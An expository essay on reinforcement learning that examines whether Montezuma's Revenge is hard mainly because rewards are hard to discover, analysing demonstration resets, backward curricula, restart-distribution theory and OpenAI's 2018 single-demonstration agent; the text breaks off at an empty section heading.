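# Demonstrations and state resets as tests of whether a hard-exploration game is hard because reward is hard to find

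## The game, the failure and the claim about its cause

Montezuma's Revenge is a video game for the Atari 2600. The player steers an explorer named Panama Joe through a pyramid of underground rooms, past skulls, ropes and laser gates, and scores points by collecting keys and jewels and opening doors. It is the best-known hard-exploration game in research on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains programs by reward. A program has to carry out a long and exact sequence of actions before it scores any points. For years, programs that outplayed people at many other Atari games scored nothing at this one.

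In 2018 several research groups gave the program help from recordings of people playing. Some started it from the middle of a recorded game, and others had it copy the recorded actions or follow a video. Scores rose from a few thousand points to tens of thousands, and several of the researchers concluded that finding the reward had been the main difficulty and learning to play a lesser one. Whether the experiments support that conclusion depends on exactly what help the program received.

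### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It receives the screen, picks an action, and gets back a new screen and a reward, a number that in an Atari game is the change in score. An episode is one complete play of the game. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on the screen. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of future rewards, with distant rewards counting somewhat less than near ones.

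Value-based methods estimate the return that will follow each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning is the standard one. DQN, the neural-network program DeepMind used in its first demonstration of learning many Atari games from the screen, is also value-based. Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly, making an action more likely if a good return followed it.

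Both kinds of method start out acting more or less at random, and both need a reward before they can improve. Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a), for action a in state s, towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If every reward so far was zero and the estimates began near zero, the target is near zero as well, and no action stands out from the rest. A basic policy-gradient update multiplies the change that would make each action likelier by the return that followed it, so when every return is zero the update is zero too. A game has sparse reward when nearly all steps are like this.

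### The first room

Joe starts near the top of the first room, close to two locked doors. The first points in the game come from a key on the far side of the room. To get it, he has to go down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a moving skull, climb a third ladder and jump to the key. He then has to go back to the doors, as *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) describes. Opening one of them uses up the key.

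The agent gets no reward on the way to the key. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) breaks the path into seven instructions and notes that an agent that has followed all seven still has a score of zero. Walking off a platform or touching the skull is fatal. Lintunen and Machado (2026) report in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* that the whole path takes about 70 decisions. DQN chooses from 18 joystick actions at each decision. A decision usually lasts four frames (screen updates). Papers mostly count experience in frames, and at four frames per decision, 200 million frames is 50 million decisions.

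What are the chances of doing this by accident? Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the probability as a product:

p(key) = p(ladder 1) × p(rope) × p(ladder 2) × p(skull) × p(ladder 3)

As an illustration, if each of the five parts had a one-in-ten chance, one attempt in 100,000 would succeed. At one in twenty, one in 3.2 million would. In general, if the first reward requires a precise sequence of N actions, the time a random player needs to reach it grows exponentially with N.

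Salimans and Chen report that uniformly random actions in the real game produce a reward about once every half a million steps. If a step is a four-frame decision, that is roughly nine hours of continuous play. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give a similar rate of one key every few hundred thousand steps, and add that a random agent gets out of the first room once every few million. *Scaling All-Goals Updates in Reinforcement Learning Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports a lower rate, with random play reaching the key once in 5 million steps. The half-million rate would predict about ten keys in that time, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap. The experiment allowed only seven actions, and such differences in set-up presumably matter. At any of these rates the reward is rare, but a long training run should still find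 it.

### OpenAI's division of the problem

OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), the blog post that announced Salimans and Chen's work, splits the agent's task into two problems. The exploration problem is to find a sequence of actions that leads to positive reward. The learning problem is to remember that sequence and generalise it to related but slightly different situations.

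This literature uses "exploration" broadly and "learning" even more broadly, so narrower terms help. Discovery is reaching a rewarded outcome for the first time, which gives the agent something to learn from. Skill acquisition is then learning to reach that outcome reliably, even when circumstances change slightly.

OpenAI trained its agent from starting points inside one recorded game, first near the end and then progressively earlier, and the agent finished with a score of 74,500. OpenAI reasons in its post that these starting points let the agent bypass most of the exploration, but it still had to learn. Because the agent succeeded, OpenAI concludes that exploration must have been harder than learning in Montezuma's Revenge and in certain similar games, such as the detective game Private Eye.

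The claim is comparative. The same post calls the remaining learning "far from trivial" and describes training runs that failed to converge. The evidence is also narrower than the claim, because the post gives a score only for Montezuma's Revenge. It is still plausible to group Private Eye with that game, because Lintunen and Machado estimate that reaching one early milestone in Private Eye, a gun, takes about 600 correctly ordered decisions.

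The argument is that if an agent can solve the game once it no longer has to discover the reward, then discovery was what had held it back. This follows only if the demonstration or reset removed the need for discovery and made little else easier.

### What a flat learning curve leaves open

Instead of running an experiment of this kind, researchers could look at how unaided agents failed. They plot training as a learning curve, which shows the average score per episode against the amount of experience. For the early agents, the curve was flat. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN still scored 0 after 200 million frames. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in which A3C, a policy-gradient agent, consistently scored 0 after more than 200 million frames.

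Those zeros do not prove that the agents never found the key. An agent that picked it up occasionally but did not learn to do so reliably would have almost the same curve, because a few keys barely change an average over many thousands of episodes. At the rate for random play, one reward per half a million decisions, an agent should find about a hundred keys in 200 million frames. The real number may have been much lower, because agents in training do not keep playing at random, and the A3C agent ended up choosing actions that killed it almost at once.

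An agent could easily collect the key a hundred times and still learn little. It has to work out which of the actions before a reward helped to earn it, which is called credit assignment. One-step Q-learning passes the key's value back by only one decision per update, and the path to the key is about 70 decisions long. Value-based agents usually store recent steps and replay samples of them. With common settings (a store of a million steps, with 32 drawn at every fourth decision), each step is replayed about eight times before newer ones replace it. If the agent found the key only as often as random play does, about two of the million stored steps would be rewarded. Networks generalise between similar screens, which helps, but two rewarded steps are very little to learn from. A basic policy-gradient method uses each episode for one update and then discards it.

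*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* attributes the game's difficulty to both long-term credit assignment and sparse reward. Burda and colleagues write that early agents could not reliably leave the first room, but that this is "not necessarily a failure of exploration", because even random play finds the key. They add that later agents reach about 2,500 points without any special exploration method. Their own run of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, averaged 2,497 points. Most of their experiments ran for about 2 billion frames.

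Ten times as much play also brings ten times as many chance encounters with the key, so we can't safely conclude from this that the learner was the problem.

 

A direct check would count keys separately from score. *Scaling All-Goals Updates in Reinforcement Learning Using Convolutional Neural Networks* did this with an agent that ignored the game's reward and practised reaching randomly chosen points on the screen. In 5 million steps, the agent picked up the key 398 times, compared with once for random play. These counts measure only discovery, which a score of zero would have hidden.

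### Agents without demonstrations or resets

Unaided agents have improved mostly through changes to how they explore, which is some evidence for OpenAI's view. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) gave their agent a bonus for unfamiliar screens. A statistical model estimated how often the agent had seen similar screens, and the bonus shrank with the square root of that count. Within 50 million frames the agent consistently got through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run settled at 6,600 points by 100 million frames. But Bellemare and colleagues also changed the learning target to include the whole return of an episode, which they found helped with or without the bonus. Later count-based agents plateaued at similar scores.

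Random network distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, instead measures novelty by prediction error. One network learns to predict the output of a second network whose random weights never change. The prediction error is the bonus, and it is larger on screens unlike those the first network has trained on. The average score was 8,152, against 2,497 for PPO without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. One run visited all 24 rooms and reached 17,500. Agents trained on the bonus alone, with no access to the score, still found more than half the rooms, and four of five runs in the best setting had a best return of 6,700.

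That is about the clearest evidence from unaided agents that looking in the right places gets an agent far, but it also shows a limit. The level has four keys and six doors, and the last room is behind two of those doors, so the agent must pass up easy points early on to have keys left at the end. Burda and colleagues found that their agent rarely discovered this strategy.

*Agent57* (2020), which combines novelty bonuses with a value-based learner, reports an average of 9,352. Its successor MEME, in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), reached 12,437 with far less play. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) compare such agents under sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one. They list MEME at 9,429 and BYOL-Hindsight, a novelty-seeking agent from 2023, at about 14,517, a value they read off a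 graph. BYOL-Hindsight's score is the highest unaided average among these results. Their own figure of 196,312 is not comparable because their method, like the earlier Go-Explore, returns the game to saved states during its search.

Newer agents have mostly aimed to learn more from less play. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which rewards an agent for improvement in its predictions, reports a nonzero score within 20 million steps and says that most novelty-seeking methods still score nothing on this game. Wayfarer, which Lintunen and Machado published in October 2026, has the best comparable average from 2025 or 2026. It averaged 4,187 over five runs of 200 million frames with sticky actions, and its median run scored 5,108. Lintunen and Machado claim the state of the art only among agents that learn from a single copy of the game, and several older agents scored higher with more play.

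| Agent | Year | Game frames | Average score | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 200 million | 0 | Lintunen and Machado |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 1 billion | 200 | *Human-level Atari 200x faster* |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 90 billion | 8,666 | *Human-level Atari 200x faster* |
| MEME | 2022 | 200 million | 2,863 | *Human-level Atari 200x faster* |
| MEME | 2022 | 1 billion | 12,437 | *Human-level Atari 200x faster* |
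| Wayfarer | 2026 | 200 million | 4,187 | Lintunen and Machado |

Test conditions differ between the rows, so small gaps in score mean little. On Private Eye, Wayfarer averaged 34,418 and DQN scored 132, compared with a human reference score of 69,571.

Wayfarer learns "options", which are behaviours lasting several decisions that it can select as single actions. With options from the first room, it can reach the key in a handful of choices instead of about 70. This makes finding the key by chance more likely, but it also means credit has to pass back through fewer choices, so the two effects can't be separated from the score alone. Lintunen and Machado tested a version that used options only for exploring. It was competitive on the games that are hardest to explore and worse overall. This supports OpenAI's diagnosis for this kind of game, but only weakly, because there were only three runs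 per game.

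## What each kind of help supplies, and what each result would mean

We can partly calculate how far a demonstration or reset removes the need for discovery without making much else easier. The calculation is easiest to see in a game where discovery is the only difficulty.

### The blind cliff walk

Before turning to Montezuma's Revenge, OpenAI tried its method on the blind cliff walk, a toy game that Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2015. The agent has to make N correct choices in a row to reach the far end of a cliff, where it gets the only reward. At each step, one action moves it forward and the other drops it off the cliff and back to the start. Nothing the agent learns about one choice helps with any other.

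Take N = 20. A random player gets all 20 choices right once in 2^20 attempts, so it needs 1,048,576 attempts on average. Most of these are short. Every attempt includes the first choice, half include the second, a quarter include the third, and so on, which gives an average length of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^19 steps, or just under 2. Multiplying attempts by length gives

2^20 × (2 − 2/2^20) = 2^21 − 2 = 2,097,150 steps

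In general the answer is 2^(N+1) − 2, so each extra choice doubles the work.

Now suppose a demonstration supplies the states along the route, and the agent starts with only the last choice left to make. Assume an idealised learner that remembers a successful sequence at once and learns nothing from a fall. It guesses right half the time, so on average it falls once and then succeeds. The start then moves back by one choice. Again the agent falls once on average, which costs one step, and then makes the new choice correctly and repeats the ones it already knows. With k choices left to the end, this stage costs 1 + k steps on average. The total is

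(1 + 1) + (1 + 2) + … + (1 + 20) = 20 + 210 = 230 steps

or N(N+1)/2 + N in general. That is about 9,000 times fewer steps than random play needs.

OpenAI describes this growth as linear in its blog post, where it writes that the agent can learn a sequence of N actions in a time linear in N, but as quadratic in the paper. Linear growth fits a count of episodes, and quadratic growth fits a count of steps. The idealised learner needs two episodes per stage, or 40 in all, so its episodes grow linearly, but its steps grow quadratically because the episodes get longer as the start moves back. In the paper's experiment, OpenAI counted the steps that a standard policy-gradient learner needed to solve the game with 95% probability. Over 20 random seeds, the count grew quadratically with demonstration starts and exponentially without them.

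Access to states along the route removes the exponential growth, and moving the start back in order saves a further factor of about five. If the same idealised learner began each episode at a random one of the 20 states, it would need about 1,200 steps, which is still far fewer than two million. Random starts are slower than ordered ones because many episodes begin at choices the learner already knows, and many others begin too far back for a lucky guess to be likely.

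That factor grows with the length of the route. Without the ordering, the training needed grows roughly with the cube of N, so on a route of 1,000 choices the ordering would reduce it by a factor of more than 150. This may be one reason why OpenAI found the ordering "vitally important" in Montezuma's Revenge, where a recording contains thousands of decisions. But the ordering isn't always needed. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that varied starting states were enough for several long robot-manipulation tasks, without a demonstration or curriculum.

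The only things to learn in the cliff walk are N binary choices. The idealised learner stores each one the first time it succeeds, so the figure of 230 leaves out almost all the effort of learning skills. Even the random player would have solved the game after a single success if it had remembered its actions. The player never has to time a jump over a moving skull or recognise a slightly different screen. OpenAI's learner was less than ideal, but it kept a separate table entry for every state, so it could not confuse them. The toy therefore cannot show that skills are easy to learn in a real game.

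Resets change what the agent practises. In the ordered version, the idealised learner makes the first choice only twice on average and the last choice 21 times, whereas a random player makes the first choice over a million times and the last one twice. If the late part of a real game needs skill, resets give the agent far more practice at it, which helps the agent acquire that skill as well as find the reward.

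### The theory of starting states

The idea is much older than the Atari experiments. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) considers a chain of n states with the goal at the right-hand end. One action moves the agent right and two move it left. An agent that chooses among them uniformly at random takes 3(2^n − n − 1) steps on average to reach the goal, which is over 10^15 when n is 50. Until it gets there, a policy-gradient method estimates the gradient as zero. Kakade and Langford point out that this estimate is quite accurate about the gradient's size but gives no direction in which to change the policy.

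They proposed a restart distribution, which is a set of states with a probability for each, from which the agent can begin. If the distribution is fairly even, they write, it can "obviate the need for explicit exploration". Their algorithm repeatedly mixes a small share of an improved policy into the current one and stops when no available improvement is large enough. The final policy then satisfies this bound:

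η_D(π\*) − η_D(π) ≤ [ε / (1 − γ)] × max d\*(s) / d_μ(s) ≤ [ε / (1 − γ)²] × max d\*(s) / μ(s)

The symbols have these meanings:

- D is the distribution of ordinary starting states. In Montezuma's Revenge it is just the opening of the game.
- μ is the restart distribution, and μ(s) is the probability of restarting in state s.
- π is the policy that training produced, and π\* is an optimal policy.
- η_D(π) is the average discounted reward that π earns from an ordinary start, multiplied by 1 − γ to keep it on the scale of a single reward.
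- γ is the discount factor.
- d\*(s) is the share of its discounted time that the optimal policy spends in state s after an ordinary start.
- d_μ(s) is the same share for π after a restart from μ.
- ε limits the improvement still available. The advantage of an action is the gain from taking it once and then returning to π. No policy's actions have an average advantage of ε or more over the states that π visits from μ.
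- max is the largest value over all states s.

The left-hand side is how far the trained policy falls short of the optimal one. Researchers now usually call the ratio on the right the distribution mismatch coefficient. It is large if the optimal policy spends time in states where the agent has had little training.

In the cliff walk, if a fall ends the episode, a random player starting normally reaches the last choice once in 2^19 attempts. The best policy reaches it every time, so the ratio d\*(s)/d_μ(s) is as large as 524,288. With restarts spread evenly over the 20 states, μ(s) is 1/20 and d\*(s) is at most 1 − γ, so d\*(s)/μ(s) is at most 20(1 − γ). The number multiplying ε/(1 − γ) in the bound therefore falls from 524,288 to at most 20.

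Roughly, the ratio corresponds to discovery and ε to what remains to be learned. Kakade and Langford get this separation, which looks like the one OpenAI wanted, by assuming a routine that can find a nearly best improvement to any policy. They do not work out how much experience the routine would need, and for a network playing from screens, gaining that experience is much of what "skill acquisition" refers to.

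The bound also depends on restarting in the right places. If μ(s) is zero in any state the optimal policy visits, the ratio d\*(s)/μ(s) is infinite and that form of the guarantee no longer holds. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing μ from prior knowledge of where an optimal policy tends to go, which a good demonstration provides. Having this knowledge is a strong assumption. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, a web page tracing this line of theory, lists their method as needing "an oracle to the optimal state distribution", meaning an assumed source of correct answers about where the best policy goes.

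The same page lists policy search by dynamic programming, or PSDP, in the same terms. In 2003 Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, in *Policy search by dynamic programming*, gave this algorithm a set of starting states for each time step. It first chooses a policy for the last step, then one for the step before, and continues back to the beginning. At each stage it picks the policy that earns the most when the already chosen later policies take over. OpenAI cites it as a way to understand the backward curriculum. The guarantee is

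V_π(s₀) ≥ V_ref(s₀) − Tε − T × d_var(μ, μ_ref)

Here V is the average reward per step from the opening state s₀, on a scale from 0 to 1, and T is the number of steps. The comparison policy, marked "ref", can be any policy the algorithm could have chosen. Each stage comes within ε of the best available choice. The term d_var is the summed difference between the supplied starting probabilities and the comparison policy's visit probabilities at each time step, averaged over the T steps. If the two match exactly, only the learning error Tε remains.

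A single demonstration of the cliff walk exactly matches the states that good play visits, because there is only one successful route. In a game with any randomness, one demonstration can't match them exactly, because good play passes through many slightly different states and a recording has only one for each moment. OpenAI reports that its agent generally could not reach the exact later states of the demonstration from an earlier start. If only identical states count, the match is so poor that the penalty T × d_var exceeds 1 and the guarantee is vacuous. The method can still work if the network treats similar screens alike, but doing so is part of the skill whose difficulty is in question.

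PSDP also keeps a separate policy for each time step and leaves the later policies unchanged while it trains earlier ones. An Atari agent normally trains one network for the whole game, so training on an early room can make it play a later room worse.

### Failure from good starting states

*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) separates exploration from error amplification, in which an agent has to allow for its own later mistakes when it makes an early decision. Even with good starting states, the standard guarantee for PSDP requires policy completeness, which means that for any policy the network can represent, it can also represent the best choice of action at any one step, given that the agent follows the original policy afterwards.

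That is a much stronger requirement than being able to represent an optimal policy. If the agent has learned the end of the game imperfectly, the best earlier move is the one that suits its flawed later play, and the network may be unable to represent that choice. The error grows as the starting point moves back toward the beginning of the game. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that PSDP and the algorithm of Kakade and Langford can both fail this way, even when the network could represent perfect play. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relaxes the condition somewhat for PSDP, requiring completeness only on average over the starting states. Any shortfall adds to the final error.

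These were failures of particular algorithms. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets*, claims a similar limit for every deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from the given set. In Li's example, an optimal policy is available, and no policy visits any state more than four times as often as the restart distribution supplies it. The learner still needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H, the number of choices.

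The construction hides the reward information. From an ordinary start, only the first H/2 choices affect the reward. Working backwards from the midpoint doesn't reveal them, because when the learner restarts in the first half, its rewards look the same for every sequence of actions except the one in which all the remaining choices are right, including those in the second half. Restarts in the second half don't reveal the right choices either. Almost every screen is new, so the learner can't recognise where it is. It still has to guess a long exact sequence, even though it restarts from all the right places.

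So good coverage of states does not always remove the need for discovery. Li's example is a worst case, designed so that partial progress earns no reward, and an Atari game that gives points along the way is much easier. The preprint also only sketches the lower-bound proofs, and Li credits the results to GPT 5.6 Pro.

The same paper has a more favourable result under a stricter coverage condition, where the error can multiply each time the start moves back. Moving the start further each time means fewer multiplications but more guessing within each stage. Li balances the two by moving back about √H choices at a time, or ten when H is 100. The work required is then exponential in √H instead of H, which is far better but still grows faster than any polynomial.

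Starting from an expert's states can also leave the agent unprepared for the states it reaches by itself. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies agents that infer a goal from expert behaviour. In each training round, expert starts reduce the interaction needed from exponential to polynomial in the horizon. But in the worst case, errors grow with the square of the horizon, because an agent that always begins where the expert was gets little practice at recovering from its own earlier mistakes. The paper proposes mixing expert starts with ordinary ones. A backward curriculum that reaches the start of the game also provides some of this practice, though late in training.

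### States already reached and recorded data

An agent can also be reset without a demonstration. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) studies agents that can return to any state they have already reached, but to no others. It gives Go-Explore, the best-known method with an archive, as an example. Such an agent gets no hint of where the reward is. The paper describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which the agent must explore to learn which states are worth returning to, but must already know this to explore efficiently.

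Mhammedi and colleagues nevertheless prove that such resets help. The learner needs only a polynomial number of episodes if it can represent the optimal action values and the game is "coverable", meaning that some distribution over states and actions covers everything that any policy would visit. The learner doesn't have to know this distribution. Comparable guarantees without resets require much stronger assumptions about what the learner can represent. The algorithm that achieves this result is computationally inefficient, and their more practical algorithm needs stricter conditions.

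The proof complicates the test because its resets improve learning directly. The agent can return to one state, repeat an action many times and average the outcomes to estimate the action's value more accurately. This advantage disappears in an unmodified Atari game, which is deterministic, because repeating an action from the same state always has the same result. Sticky actions restore the advantage by adding randomness.

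The benefit also depends on the learning method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that the same kind of access does not make policy-learning methods efficient in general, even when the policies they can choose from include an optimal one. An archive that helps a value-based agent may therefore be of little help to a policy-gradient agent.

Recorded play can help without any resets. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives a Q-learning agent a fixed set of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The agent also plays for itself, always from the ordinary start, and trains on both kinds of experience. It doesn't have to copy the recorded actions. The data can include plenty of bad play, provided they also cover a good policy.

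Under fairly strong assumptions about the network and the game, the amount of experience the agent needs grows with the square of a "transfer coefficient". This coefficient compares the errors in the agent's value estimates along a good policy's route with its errors on the recorded data. It plays the same role as the mismatch ratio for restarts, but it concerns the data the agent has rather than the places it can go. The data only need to cover what one good policy does, not everything that any policy might do.

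An agent trained only on a recording can fail even if the recording contains rewards and an optimal route. Song and colleagues give an example with three states, A, B and C. From A the agent can go to B, where either action earns a reward, or to C, where only one does. The recording covers A and B but not C. Both moves from A look equally good, because the agent could also earn a reward at C if it knew the right action there. If it goes to C, it has to guess. With a little play of its own, it could learn which action earns the reward.

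The agent also has to keep training on the recorded steps. Song and colleagues make them a fixed, significant share of every update, because an agent that trains on them first and then moves on to its own play may forget them. If an agent fails after being shown the reward, it may be struggling to retain what it was shown rather than to find the reward.

### Comparing the aids

Researchers have tried several aids on Montezuma's Revenge, which differ in how much they supply besides the reward. With recorded actions, the agent learns to copy the player. With video checkpoints, it earns extra reward for reaching situations like those in successive parts of a video. An archive stores states the agent has found for itself.

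| Aid | Location of reward | Correct actions | Shorter horizon | Denser reward | Ordered curriculum | Practice concentrated on late states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resets to a demonstration, moving backwards | Yes | No | Yes, until the start reaches the opening | No | Yes, from end to beginning | Yes, heavily |
| Resets to a demonstration, in no order | Yes | No | Yes, from most starts | No | No | More than in ordinary play |
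| Recorded actions | Yes, if the recording includes rewards | Yes | No | No, but there is a training signal at every recorded step | No | In the recorded data only |
| Video checkpoints | Indirectly, by marking the route | No | Yes, to the next checkpoint | Yes | Yes, from beginning to end | No |
| Archive | No, the agent has to find it | Only those the agent found itself | Yes, when searching from a stored state | No | Not by itself | Only if the agent favours those states |

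With resets, a larger share of episodes ends in success, but resets do not count as "denser reward" because they do not change the game's reward. OpenAI's agent replays some recorded actions before each start to fill its network's short-term memory, but OpenAI excludes those actions from training.

Each of these aids does more than show the agent where the reward is. The shorter horizon probably complicates the test most. Each time the backward curriculum moves the start back by one choice, the agent has one new choice to get right, followed by play it has mostly mastered. This makes credit assignment easier as well as discovery.

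Recorded data in the style of Song and colleagues come closer to a clean test because they don't change the starting point or the reward, although they contain correct actions. If an agent succeeded with backward resets but failed with the same demonstration as data, a likely reason would be the shorter horizon or the extra practice on the later part of the game. Comparing ordered with unordered resets would isolate the effect of the curriculum.

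### Reading the possible results

A fair test would train the same learner with and without the aid, for the same amount of experience. It would then test the agent without the aid, from the start of the game and with some randomness added, to check whether it had learned more than one sequence of button presses. Researchers would also need to count how often the agent reached the reward during training, separately from its score.

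| Result with the aid | What it would imply | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and robust learning | Discovery was the main obstacle, and the remaining skill was cheap for this learner. | The aid also made credit assignment easier or gave extra practice where it was needed. |
| Slow learning that ends in success | Discovery was an obstacle, but skill acquisition was expensive too. Discovery could still be the harder of the two. | The agent still had to discover parts of the route between starting points or checkpoints. |
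| Success only on the recorded route | The aid supplied one working sequence, and the agent memorised it. The result says little about how hard the skill is. | The test added so much randomness that a skilled player would have failed as well. |
| Failure despite the aid | Removing discovery was not enough for this learner, if the aid did remove it. | Good starting states left an exact sequence to guess, as in Li's example, or the training settings were poor. |
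| Failure with the reward already in the data | The agent did not need to find the reward, so the obstacle was probably credit assignment, forgetting or interference. | The data left out the places where the agent's own choices took it, as in the three-state example. |

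## Starting the agent from states in one demonstration

OpenAI's agent needed about 50 billion frames to learn Montezuma's Revenge with a backward curriculum, so the experiment gives some evidence about how much training the game's skills require, as well as how hard its rewards are to find.

### The procedure

The researchers, who describe themselves as novices, made the recording with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. Rewinding helped them in much the same way that resets later helped the agent. The recording scores 71,500 points in about 15 minutes, less than a tenth of the scores expert players report without such tools.

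Training repeats these steps, beginning with a reset point at the end of the recording:

1. Each of 1,024 copies of the game picks a starting state at random from a short stretch of the recording just before the reset point. This gives the agent several nearby starts to practise from instead of one.
2. The recorded steps just before that state fill the network's short-term memory.
3. The agent plays on by itself. The attempt counts as a success if the agent scores at least as much as the player did over the rest of the recording.
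4. PPO updates the network using the game score alone. The agent gets no reward for resembling the player.
5. If at least 20% of attempts succeed, the reset point moves back a little.

Training ends when the reset point reaches the opening of the game. OpenAI illustrates the method with the first room. The agent starts right in front of the key and needs only one jump to reach it. Once it makes that jump consistently, it starts halfway up the ladder to the key, then in front of the skull, then on the rope. In the full curriculum, the agent learns this room last because the recording begins there.

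A 20% success threshold becomes stricter as the start moves back. Suppose one fatal slip spoils an attempt. Over the last minute of the game, or 900 decisions at four frames each, the agent could slip on average once in about 560 decisions and still succeed 20% of the time. From the opening, with about 13,500 decisions to make, it could slip only once in about 8,400. Spare lives allow more slips, but the agent still has to become much more reliable during training. It therefore learns some skill from the curriculum, at least in coping with the randomness of its own choices.

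### The score and its price

The trained agent scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes of play. Much of its route followed the recording, but it departed from it to collect more diamonds and to use a key that reappears after enough time has passed, a feature the researchers had not known about.

The score comes from a single game that OpenAI recorded. OpenAI reports an average of 10,000 with sticky actions but gives no average for undisturbed play.

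Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, equivalent to nearly five years on one. The 50 billion frames come to about 26 years of continuous play. On average, the agent played nearly eleven days for each second that the starting point moved back.

Whether OpenAI's agent learned quickly depends on the comparison. It used 250 times the usual benchmark budget of 200 million frames, and MEME, an unaided agent, reached a sixth of its score with a fiftieth of the frames. But OpenAI's agent scored more than eight times as much as Agent57 with little more than half the frames.

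We can also compare OpenAI's agent with the idealised learner of the cliff walk, which has almost no skill to acquire because it needs only one success at each choice. That learner would get through 13,500 choices in about 365 million frames, and OpenAI's agent used about 137 times as many. Some of the extra play went into finding the right moves between one starting point and the next, but much of it presumably went into learning to make those moves reliably. So learning took a lot of play even with the demonstration, although it may still have taken much less than discovery would have.

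At the rate of one reward per half a million decisions, random play would reach the first key about 25,000 times in the budget of 50 billion frames. An unaided agent with that much experience would have plenty of examples of the first reward, but it would lack examples of the long route after it, through later rooms that random play almost never reaches. If discovery was the main obstacle on this budget, the difficulty was in discovering the later rewards.

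We can't tell how much of the score came from the resets, because OpenAI does not report a run with the same network and the same amount of play but no demonstration. The network was much larger than usual for Atari games, and OpenAI found that it needed the extra size to beat such a long demonstration. Running 1,024 games at once also helps the agent discover useful moves, since a move that works once in a thousand attempts will work about once each time all the games try it. An agent without a demonstration might have benefited from both. Agent57's low score after even more play suggests that experience alone would not have been enough, but Agent57 learns differently and uses a different network.

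### Failed runs and failed games

OpenAI's blog post reports that results varied widely between runs and that some runs on Montezuma's Revenge failed to converge. The paper explains that training cost too much to measure how consistent the method was. The score of 74,500 therefore comes from a successful run, with no published success rate.

Part of the difficulty was the entropy bonus, a term in PPO's training objective that rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. With too much randomness, the agent makes too many mistakes to match the player's score from the opening, but with too little it stops trying alternatives and no longer improves. This balance was probably hard to find because, as the arithmetic above suggests, randomness that does little harm over one minute can ruin a fifteen-minute game. OpenAI had to tune the bonus carefully, together with the learning rate and the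 scaling of rewards.

The agent needs this randomness because it still has to discover some moves, even with resets. Each time the start moves back, the agent may face a jump or climb it has never made. If a run gets stuck, the agent may have failed to find the next move, or found it but failed to make it reliably.

OpenAI also tried the method on other Atari games, but for Gravitar and Pitfall it found no training settings that worked for the whole curriculum. It reports that the agent was much worse at treating similar screens alike in these games. The researchers suspected that the screens were harder to read. They found the games difficult to play themselves when the picture was reduced to the 105 by 80 grey pixels the agent received, and larger and deeper networks helped somewhat.

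If they were right, the remaining obstacle was skill. A demonstration gave the agent the same kind of access to later states as in Montezuma's Revenge, but this time access was not enough. Reward in Pitfall is certainly hard to find, though. *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues, 2018) reports that its learning agent collected none without a demonstration. So when unaided agents score nothing, discovery is clearly one obstacle, but it may not be the only one.

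The reduced picture alone can't explain the failure in 2018, because a later agent scored well on Pitfall with slightly less visual detail than OpenAI's agent had. Mhammedi and Cohan trained this agent on grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, also using PPO and a backward curriculum. It averaged 101,972 with sticky actions, and the worst of their ten sets of runs averaged 97,090. They trained on ten demonstrations at a time and cut each into ten segments at points where the score changed. More varied starts, shorter stretches of play or a better network could each explain the better result.

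OpenAI's claim covers only games similar to Montezuma's Revenge, so the two failures do not contradict it. But OpenAI doesn't say how to judge whether a game is similar. If a game counts as similar only when the method works on it, no failure could contradict the claim.

### Starting anywhere in the recording

Agents had been reset to states from human play before 2018. In 2016, Ionel-Alexandru Hosu and Traian Rebedea proposed human checkpoint replay, in which an agent starts its episodes from states saved during human play, in no particular order. They reported a substantial improvement over earlier learning agents on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. On Montezuma's Revenge, the score to beat was low, because DQN had scored 0.

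OpenAI writes that it needed the backward order to get any benefit from its demonstration. The two reports are compatible if unordered starts are enough for a few early points but not for a whole game. But OpenAI gives no scores for unordered starts, so we can't tell how badly they did. Its post adds that other researchers had reported benefits from unordered resets combined with imitation.

Aytar and colleagues tried something similar with an agent that earned a small reward each time it reached a situation like the next one in a video. They also restarted the agent from points along its own earlier play and found "minimal improvement", but they give no figure. This is weak evidence about unordered resets in general, because the video rewards had already made the game's own rewards much easier to find.

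OpenAI's observation is more puzzling. A recording that scores 71,500 points contains many rewards, so a random starting point in it will often be near one. If finding reward were the only difficulty, starting from randomly chosen points should have helped a great deal.

### Growing outwards from a goal

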